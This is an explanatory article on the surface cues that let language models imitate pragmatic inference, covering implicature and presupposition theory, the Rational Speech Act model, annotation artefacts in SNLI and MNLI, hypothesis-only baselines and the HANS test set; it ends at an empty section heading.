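# Surface shortcuts that imitate pragmatic inference in language models

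## Pragmatic inference and the shortcuts that can imitate it

Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words, using the context and the speaker's likely aims. A person who hears "I've read some of your book" normally concludes that the speaker has not finished it, although the sentence would also be true if the speaker had. Philosophers and linguists have studied such inferences for well over a century, and researchers now also use them to test language models, the programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words and that underlie today's chatbots. The models often give the same answers as people, but it is still unclear how they arrive at them. A model might do something that amounts to reasoning about the speaker, or it might rely on a shortcut, a rule based on surface cues that gives right answers on a particular set of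 questions but fails when the cue and the intended inference lead to different answers.

### What people infer

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) introduced the word implicature for something that a speaker suggests without literally saying it. In one of his examples, a driver whose car is stranded says that the petrol has run out, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, but the driver can take that as part of the message, because the answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought so.

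In a scalar implicature, using a weaker word suggests that a stronger one does not apply. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo did not eat all of it. This observation is older than Grice. *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, a chapter on Grice's distinctions, quotes John Stuart Mill making it in 1867. Mill wrote that if I tell you I saw some of your children today, you may conclude that I did not see them all, because I would most likely have said so if I had. He also noted that this works only if I knew whether the children I saw were all of them.

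A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" takes for granted that Jo has a cat. Linguists call the word or construction that creates the presupposition its trigger, which here is the possessive "Jo's cat". They also use the term for scalar implicatures, so "some" is the trigger in the cake sentence. Triggers are common in ordinary speech, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many, including "know", "before" and "stop". Saying that someone stopped doing something takes for granted that they used to do it.

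Presuppositions have the unusual property of projection, which means they survive when their trigger appears under negation, in a question or in a conditional. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples "Jo's cat didn't yawn", "Did Jo's cat yawn?" and "If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK". All three presuppose that Jo has a cat, although none commits the speaker to the cat having yawned. Implicatures can be cancelled, which means a later remark can withdraw or weaken them. A speaker can say "Jo ate some of the cake" and then add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction.

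The table shows all of this in one sentence, "Jo's cat ate some of the cake." For comparison, it also includes an ordinary entailment, which is a conclusion that must be true if the sentence is true.

| Conclusion | Kind | Still follows from "Did Jo's cat eat some of the cake?" | Speaker can take it back without contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat ate something | entailment | no | no |
| Jo has a cat | presupposition | yes | no |
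| The cat did not eat all of the cake | scalar implicature | no | yes |

The pattern has exceptions. In "Jo's cat didn't yawn: Jo has no cat", the second clause cancels the presupposition that Jo has a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such direct denial normally works only when the trigger is under another operator, such as negation.

### From "some" to "not all"

Grice explained implicatures by treating conversation as a cooperative activity. Participants expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the talk requires, and more specific expectations, which Grice called maxims, follow from that. Two of them matter here. Speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and they should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out how a listener gets from "Alex ate some of the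 cookies" to "not all":

1. The speaker chose "some", although the sentence with "all" would have been relevant and more informative.
2. A speaker who knew the sentence with "all" to be true would have used it.
3. The speaker knows whether it is true.
4. So it is false.

The third line is Mill's condition that the speaker knows whether Alex ate all of the cookies. The textbook chapter *Modeling pragmatic inference* points out that without this condition, the listener may conclude only that the speaker does not know.

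Grice allowed listeners to grasp an implicature intuitively, without going through these steps, provided an argument could replace the intuition. The derivation is therefore a standard for justifying the inference, and it leaves open how listeners reach it. This makes it awkward to require a language model to follow the exact steps.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, now known as the Rational Speech Act model. They showed people small sets of objects. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another group heard a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and at 0.99 with the second's (0.87 after removing predictions of exactly 0 or 100). The displays were very simple and the messages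 were single words, so the fit is better evidence of how people reason in these games than in open conversation.

The model has three layers. In Degen's version a literal listener L₀ hears an utterance u, rules out every state of the world s in which u is false, and otherwise keeps to prior beliefs P(s):

L₀(s | u) ∝ T(u, s) × P(s)

Here T(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is not, and ∝ means "in proportion to": the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. A speaker S₁ who wants to convey s prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to s, minus whatever each utterance costs to produce:

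S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(s | u) − cost(u)))

The number α expresses how rational the speaker is, that is, how strictly the speaker picks the best utterance. Finally, a pragmatic listener L₁ works backwards from the utterance to the state that would have made a speaker choose it:

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

In the smallest possible case, Alex ate either some but not all of the cookies or all of them, and both states are equally likely beforehand. The speaker can use the sentence with "some" or "all", with no penalty for either, and α is 1. "Some" is literally true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only in the second state, so the listener who hears it gives that state a probability of 1.

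With no costs and α at 1, the speaker's formula reduces to choosing each utterance in proportion to those numbers. If Alex left some cookies, "all" would be false and the speaker always uses "some". If Alex finished them, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1, so the speaker uses "some" a third of the time. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives the "not all" reading a probability of

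(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4.

The literal listener assigned it a probability of 1/2. The difference is the implicature, which comes entirely from the sentence the speaker did not use.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. With α at 2, the same sum gives 5/6, because a stricter speaker is less likely to say "some" when the plate is empty. If everyone knows that Alex usually finishes the cookies, with probability 0.8, then "some" raises the probability of "not all" only from 0.2 to 0.36. Degen cites preliminary evidence that prior beliefs affect people's scalar inferences less than the model predicts. The speaker's knowledge matters too. *Modeling pragmatic inference* describes a version by Goodman and Stuhlmüller in which the speaker may have seen only two of three apples. A listener who knows this is less likely to conclude that not all of the apples are red, and experiments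 supported this prediction. The model does not supply the list of things the speaker could have said. Researchers usually write that list by hand, although Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had language models propose the alternatives.

Not all people draw the inference, and those who do may not draw it every time. A listener who judges "Some elephants are mammals" to be false has taken "some" to mean "some but not all", while one who judges it true has apparently kept to the literal meaning. Huang and Snedeker (2018) note in *Some inferences still take time* that the earliest experiments on such sentences recorded response times as well as answers.

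### How researchers turned inference into a test

Much of the evidence on language models comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the hypothesis cannot be true when the premise is, and "neutral" otherwise.

Researchers needed many labelled pairs to train models on this task, so they paid people online to write them. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built SNLI, the Stanford NLI corpus, by showing workers the caption of a photograph without the photograph (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions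 offered "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs.

MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, was built the same way but with more varied premises (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). The premises came from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction, and 387 workers wrote the hypotheses. The corpus has 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training portion, so researchers can also test a model on genres it has not trained on.

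In both projects, workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. A worker who had to write hundreds of definitely false sentences could choose how to make each one false, and habits in those choices could leave patterns in the wording. Bowman and colleagues saw a few workers reuse the same sentence for many different captions, and warned against it. Hypotheses in SNLI also tend to be about as short as possible, averaging 8.3 words against 14.1 for the premises.

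Both teams checked the labels by giving a portion of the pairs to four more workers. In SNLI, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. The MNLI figures are almost the same. Annotators disagree partly because "follows from" is a loose notion. For example, one MNLI pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The official label is neutral, but one annotator chose entailment.

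Scalar implicatures can be labeled logically or pragmatically. Suppose the premise is "Alex ate some of the cookies" and the hypothesis is "Alex did not eat all of the cookies." The logical label is neutral, because Alex may have eaten every cookie. The pragmatic label is entailment, because a listener would normally infer the hypothesis. Jeretič and colleagues give such pairs both labels in IMPPRES, their test set for implicature and presupposition. A model that answers "neutral" has therefore not necessarily misunderstood anything.

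Researchers have given these tests to two quite different kinds of system. Until the early 2020s, most were classifiers made by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a chosen dataset. Jeretič and colleagues, for example, used MNLI to fine-tune BERT, a language model that had learnt by filling in missing words. The resulting system can only read a premise and a hypothesis joined together and output one of the three labels. It chose the official label for 86.6% of the pairs in MNLI's development set.

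A chat model needs no such training. The researcher asks the question in a plainly worded prompt and reads the reply. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) shows the usual variations on this method. It had models play a guessing game in which a clue such as "Early winter" stands for a point between "Hot" and "Cold". One condition prompted for an immediate answer and another for step-by-step reasoning. Where the probability of each possible answer could not be read directly, the study estimated it from 32 replies. The largest models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (since overtaken by newer models), guessed about as accurately as people.

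A fine-tuned classifier learns from several hundred thousand pairs that workers wrote under the same instructions as the test pairs, so it can pick up shortcuts from those workers' writing habits. A chat model's shortcuts are more likely to come from general regularities of text, such as which words often appear together and which statements are usually true.

A system can score fairly well on these datasets using only surface features. Bowman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the difference in length between the two sentences, the overlap between their words, and the words and word pairs they contained. It labelled 78.2% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with about 34% for always choosing the most common label. In tests by Williams and colleagues, a network that adds up the word representations in each sentence, and so ignores word order, reached 80.6% on SNLI but only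 about 65% on MNLI. A score around 80% on SNLI is therefore not evidence of much understanding, although these results do not prove that stronger models work in the same way.

### Three routes to one answer

Suppose a test gives the premise "Alex ate some of the cookies" and the hypothesis "Alex did not eat all of the cookies", and the expected answer is entailment. A system can reach this answer by comparing what the speaker said with what they could have said, as in Grice's argument or the Rational Speech Act model. The speaker would have said "all" if it were true, but said "some" instead.

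A model can also reach the expected answer by association. "Some" and "not all" often occur together in text, and a model that has learnt to answer "entailment" whenever "some" appears in the premise and "not all" in the hypothesis needs no notion of a speaker. Or it can ignore the premise and judge only whether the hypothesis is plausible. People seldom finish a whole batch of cookies, so the hypothesis that someone did not eat them all is probably true regardless of the premise.

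On a thousand items like this one, all three systems would score 100%. They come apart only when somebody changes the item:

| What the system receives as the premise | Comparison | Association | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alex ate some of the cookies." | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Nothing | no basis for an answer | no basis for an answer | entailment |
| "Alex ate all of the cookies." | contradiction | no cue to go by | entailment |
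| "Alex ate some of the cookies. In fact, Alex ate all of them." | contradiction | entailment | entailment |
| "Alex ate some of the cookies", from a speaker who found one of two tins empty and has not opened the other | neutral | entailment | entailment |

Real systems mix these routes more than is shown here, and people use association and plausibility too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, it is conventional for speakers who say "Some athletes smoke" to convey that not all do, so a listener may well have memorized the pairing of "some" with "not all". Plausibility also enters the Rational Speech Act formulas, as the prior P(s). An association counts as a shortcut when it persists after the speaker has cancelled the implicature or turns out not to have known the facts. Plausibility counts as one when it replaces the premise instead of being weighed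 with it.

Accuracy on unaltered items cannot distinguish these routes, but several kinds of test might. In partial-input tests, researchers withhold the premise and see how much of the score remains. Some test sets use items in which a familiar cue, such as a negation word or heavy word overlap, points to the wrong label. Others use contrastive items, which differ from an original by a small edit that changes the correct answer. Pairs built from templates place the same trigger under negation, in questions and in conditionals, to check for projection. Attribution methods estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer. With chat models, researchers often compare the model's reading of each item with people's readings, or keep the utterance fixed and change what the speaker knows or wants. Other studies change the training, either by removing the cues or by teaching models to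 consider what else the speaker could have said.

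## Tests that hide part of the question

In the hypothesis-only test, the best known of the partial-input tests, researchers remove the premise from each sentence pair, train a classifier on the hypotheses alone and measure how often it still predicts the right label. Without the premise, the classifier should have little basis for choosing a label. For example, "The pets are sitting on a couch" may be true or false, depending on the photograph it describes.

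*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) breaks such tests into four steps. The researcher decides which part of each item to keep, cuts the training and test items down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the shortened training items, and tests it on the shortened test items. The score is usually compared with the majority baseline, which is the score for giving the most common label every time, or about 33% with three equally common labels. A much higher hypothesis-only score means that the hypotheses contain information about their labels. If they do because of how people made the dataset, researchers call this a dataset artefact.

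### What the hypotheses give away

In 2018 two teams independently ran this test on SNLI and MNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
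| MNLI, genres seen in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MNLI, other genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

Bowman and colleagues' simple classifier for SNLI used both sentences and reached 78.2% accuracy, only about 11 points higher than a program that worked without the premise.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

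PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The fraction divides how often the word and the label occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated. A score of zero means the word gives no information about the label, and a positive score means the label is more likely when the word is present. The team first added 100 to every count (add-100 smoothing) to keep rare words from dominating the list.

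The following counts are invented, for a toy dataset that contains only three different words:

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| unicycle | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| person | 3,700 | 3,700 | 2,980 |

In the raw counts, "nobody" and "unicycle" both occur only in contradictions, so they get the same PMI, log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. After smoothing, "nobody" has 800 of its 1,000 occurrences in contradictions. The whole table now adds up to 12,000, of which 4,000 are in the contradiction column:

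PMI(nobody, contradiction) = log [ (800/12,000) / ( (1,000/12,000) × (4,000/12,000) ) ] = log 2.4 ≈ 0.88

For "unicycle" the smoothed counts are 120 out of 320, and the score falls to log 1.125, about 0.12. The 20 uses of "unicycle" might all come from one worker, whereas 700 uses of "nobody" suggest a common habit.

In the real data, the high-scoring words point to a few ways of writing hypotheses quickly:

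| Label | Telltale words in SNLI | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | Replace a specific word with a general one, or an exact number with "at least" |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | Add a detail that the premise leaves open |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, or describe something incompatible with it |

Someone who is asleep cannot be doing whatever the caption describes, so "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the mentions of cats to the many photographs of dogs. They also suspect that workers were influenced by the sample captions in their instructions, which contained "animals", "outdoors" and an added purpose. A count in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every SNLI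 hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction, while phrases about intentions, such as "going to" and "waiting for", tend to mark neutral hypotheses.

Hypothesis length is another cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise and many neutral hypotheses by adding to it.

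No single word accounts for much of the 67% score, which comes from many small patterns in wording, including whole phrases. Of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI, the most frequent appears in only 3.2% of contradictions. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. A classifier that used only such patterns, with gaps allowed between the words, reached 64.4% on SNLI.

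These habits matter for pragmatic inference because researchers often fine-tune a model on MNLI before testing it on implicatures. In MNLI, "some" is among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses, and negation words are typical of contradictions. The hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also associated "not" with contradiction. If the premise is "Alex ate some of the cookies" and the hypothesis is "Alex did not eat all of the cookies", that cue favors contradiction, which is wrong on both the logical and the pragmatic reading of the premise. In other test pairs, the same cues could produce the pragmatic answer by accident.

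### Beyond SNLI and MNLI

The other 2018 study, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, covered ten datasets. In two, people wrote a hypothesis for a given label ("elicited" in the table). In five, people labelled pairs assembled by a program ("judged"). The remaining three converted data from other language tasks into sentence pairs ("recast"). The classifier was a neural network given only the hypothesis.

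| Dataset | How people made it | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (development set) | elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | judged | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | recast | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1% | 57.5% |
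| DPR | recast | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. The gaps for SNLI and MNLI are large, as one would expect if the problem comes from workers writing sentences to fit an assigned label, but the SPR result shows that datasets built by other methods can also contain clues to the label.

The clues that leak also vary between datasets. In FN+, the classifier had apparently learnt to use bad grammar as a cue. A program made the FN+ hypotheses by replacing one word of the premise, and bad replacements often left broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". When Poliak and colleagues checked samples by hand, 88% of 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

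SPR items test claims about the participants in an event, such as whether they were sentient. The classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. Plausibility is enough to get both right without the premise, as in the cookie example. Poliak and colleagues hesitate to call relying on plausibility a mistake, since background knowledge is part of understanding language. But a right answer on such an item is little evidence that the system drew an inference from the premise. For the same reason, *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) withheld both context and utterance from chat models to measure their prior beliefs.

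On the remaining four datasets, the classifier gave the most common label every time. One reason is that their words are spread more evenly across the labels. In MPE, the hypotheses are simplified captions, not sentences written to fit a label, and even the most predictive frequent words are only moderately associated with one label. "Sitting" goes with contradiction 51% of the time, compared with 88% for "sleeping" in SNLI. In DPR, each original sentence produces two hypotheses with almost the same words, one entailed and one not.

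These four are also the smallest of the ten, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the classifier may just have had too little to learn from. In DPR, for example, one hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", and the hidden premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient". Most people could guess the label without the premise, so the classifier's 50% on DPR reflects its own weakness as much as the quality of the data.

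### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers increasingly have language models write test items, which is cheaper than paying people. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) asked whether this removes the artefacts in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B captions from SNLI and the instructions its workers had received, and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each model. They then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone.

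| Who wrote the hypotheses | BERT, hypothesis only |
|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama-2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The text written by models revealed its labels far more than the text written by workers. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote. Some telltale words, such as "couch" in Mistral's contradictions, came from the example in the prompt. In the extended study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier given only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each model-written set, while the same method barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

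Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's in a hand-checked sample, so bad labels do not explain this. Each item can be sound while the collection still contains patterns that reveal the answers. All three models are now old, and the researchers deliberately left the models' output unfiltered, so the figures show what happens without precautions.

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. GPT-5.2 wrote the benchmark under rules aimed at the known cues. It could not build a contradiction by merely adding "not", use hedges such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, or let the hypotheses for one premise differ in length by more than four words. The team also had it rewrite pairs that a word-counting classifier or an existing NLI model could label. Despite the rules, at least one of them could label about 98%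 of the 23,712 pairs in the first round.

The other 98% were not necessarily full of giveaways. The NLI model read the premise as well as the hypothesis, so it may have labelled many pairs correctly by ordinary inference that needed no knowledge of the region. The surviving pairs may still contain cues that neither classifier used.

### Whether models use the leak

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a classifier could do well on a dataset without using the premises, but not whether a classifier trained on whole pairs actually ignores them.

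Gururangan and colleagues thought it largely did. They called the test items that fastText had labelled correctly "easy" and the others "hard", then ran three of the best classifiers of the time on complete pairs. The strongest scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues counted an item as hard only if every telltale phrase in it pointed to a wrong label. InferSent, an older network, scored 97.2% on their easy items and 58.9% on their hard ones. The newer RoBERTa narrowed the gap, scoring 98.9% and 75.8%.

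Such gaps suggest that the classifiers rely on cues, but the hard items may also be hard for other reasons. An unusual hypothesis might require a subtler inference or have a label that people dispute.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, avoided this problem by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise. They compare the classifier to a student who learns from exercises that happen to give the answers away. The student has to rely on the giveaways when half of each exercise is missing, but may still learn to do the exercises properly when they are complete.

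For the experiment, they picked SNLI items that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking the ox in a lush green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

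RoBERTa, trained on ordinary complete pairs, correctly labelled 76% to 90% of the edited items for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. A word-based model with access to both sentences got 16% of the edited SNLI items right, so the edits were not easy to spot from the vocabulary. Results were similar on 300 items from a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

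RoBERTa clearly used the premises, though the title's "but they don't" is a little too strong. Accuracy averaged about 73% over the six changes, compared with 91% on the normal SNLI test set, and the weak result for neutral hypotheses is what one would expect if an added detail still biased the model towards "neutral". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more cautiously that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring context, but cannot prove that it does.

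Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea and tried it on more datasets in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took items that a model had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction", replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset and counted how often the model's answer changed. "The other men were shuffled around" may follow from "The other men shuffled", but it has nothing to do with "The dog barked", so the answer should become "neutral".

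The result depended heavily on the dataset. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset with little leakage, changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time. Models fine-tuned on MNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, even though the new premise was completely irrelevant. But leakage did not always have this effect. Models trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension dataset that leaks badly in partial-input tests, still responded to almost every swap.

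Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning. On MNLI, it changed its answer 92.9% of the time when the prompt contained only instructions, and 62.0% of the time when three worked examples of each label were added. Its accuracy on normal items rose with the examples. A few examples from a leaky dataset may be enough to teach a model to exploit the leak, although the team suspects that GPT-3 had also memorised parts of MNLI.

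A model that answers "entailment" whenever the two sentences share many words would still pass this test, because random premises rarely share words with the hypothesis.

With newer chat models, even a high partial-input score is harder to interpret. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly. Some of the written reasoning was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or worked out what the question must have been. When they tried to reconstruct a science question, they had recovered its meaning in 83% of the cases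 they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly.

A model's written reasoning does not always accurately show how it reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as tentative evidence. If the reasoning is roughly accurate, though, the models succeeded by inferring what the writer of the options wanted to know. That is fairly close to pragmatic inference, and it would be odd to call it a shortcut in the same sense as spotting the word "nobody".

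### What a low score can miss

Feng and colleagues built artificial versions of SNLI to show that a dataset can pass a partial-input test and still be trivial. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two together determined the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
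| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains all three labels, so a single code word gives no information about the label. A model given both code words can get every item right by learning nine combinations, without understanding any English.

They found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. BERT reached 70.1% accuracy with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With that noun, it correctly labeled 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had gotten wrong. For example, it changed its label for "The young boy is crying" to contradiction when the added noun was "camera". It did so because children in captions that end in "camera" are usually smiling, as the most similar training items show.

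A more recent example is verb frequency. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found that in entailed pairs the hypothesis tends to have a more common verb than the premise. This is because general words are usually more frequent than specific ones, and a specific statement such as "X whispers to Y" entails the more general "X talks to Y". A hypothesis-only test would catch part of this pattern, since entailed hypotheses have more common verbs on average, but it would miss the difference in frequency between the two verbs.

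The team split a test set by whether this cue pointed to the right label and scored models on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Llama-3-70B scored 84.3 when the cue was right and 70.6 when it was wrong. Fine-tuning could make the difference much larger. After training on another inference dataset, Mistral-7B gained 18 points on the pairs where the cue was right and less than 2 on the others. An overall score would have shown a solid improvement but not the difference between the two groups.

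The hidden part of an item can also contain the artefact. In fact verification, a system reads a claim and some evidence and answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, varied how they made the items with insufficient evidence but kept the claims comparable, so a test that hid the evidence would have missed the differences between the versions. In one version, a fixed placeholder replaced the evidence. A classifier trained on this version recognised every placeholder item in testing. It recognised none of 54 items whose evidence was on the right topic but did not settle the claim, and it usually labelled those claims "supported". Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, handled this kind of evidence well, but it lost the ability in all five training runs on the placeholder version.

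## Test sets built so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer

Withholding the premise can expose only cues in the hypothesis, so it doesn't catch a model that compares the two sentences superficially, for instance by checking whether they share most of their words. To catch such a model, researchers give it both sentences and state the suspected shortcut as an exact rule. They write some items on which the rule gives the right answer and others on which it gives the wrong one. A model that follows the rule should do very well on the first group and very badly on the second, while a model that understands the sentences should do about equally well on both.

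### Three rules about shared words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known test set of this kind. HANS targets three rules that a model could easily learn from MNLI, where pairs that fit the rules far outnumber pairs that break them.

| Rule | Pair on which it is right | Pair on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
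| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge. | The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor paid the judge. |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

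For each of the three rules, the team wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with different words to produce 1,000 sentence pairs, or 30,000 in all. The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical overlap rule, so the team made sure that the items for a broader rule did not also fall under a narrower one.

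Two controls rule out other explanations for a wrong answer. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs it appears with, so there are no pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without comparing the sentences. Some items also depend on which constructions a verb can take. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could learn this only from examples in which a whole clause follows "believed". The test set therefore includes only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI's training set.

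The HANS study tested four models trained on MNLI: BERT and three older networks. Where the shortcut rules gave the right answer, all four models were nearly always correct. Where the rules gave the wrong answer, accuracy was mostly below 10%. Random guessing would score 50%, since HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment". A score near zero is more informative than one near 50%, because a model has to follow a consistent rule to be wrong almost every time.

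BERT did somewhat better than the others, but very unevenly:

- It correctly rejected 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs that merely swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".
- Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected "The doctor resigned" in 49% of such pairs, but never rejected "The lawyer danced".

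The second result suggests that BERT had learnt something about the clause directly after "if", but not that a conditional leaves open whether either clause is true.

HANS is also fairly hard for people. On a sample, crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. Some of the sentences briefly mislead readers, and earlier experiments found that the misreading can last. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people answered that Jerry had played the violin. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%), so the three rules probably do not explain their mistakes.

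### Where HANS touches on pragmatics

HANS is mainly a test of grammar, but some of its examples involve implicature. The premise "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, so "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral. McCoy and colleagues point out that the premise still suggests the actor did not, which would make the pair a contradiction by the looser standard NLI annotators use. This is one reason they merged the two labels into "non-entailment". The pair gets that label on either reading, so HANS cannot show whether a model noticed the implicature.

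Other HANS items contain presupposition triggers. "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" and "The lawyer didn't know that the judges shouted" both presuppose that the judges shouted. A model that follows the constituent rule gets both right, because "the judges shouted" is a complete clause in each. It would seem to handle projection without representing what a speaker takes for granted. The rule fails on "The lawyer claimed that the judges shouted", which contains the same clause but does not commit the speaker to it. A test of presuppositions in embedded clauses therefore needs verbs such as "claim" as well as verbs such as "know".

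### Arguments and the word "not"

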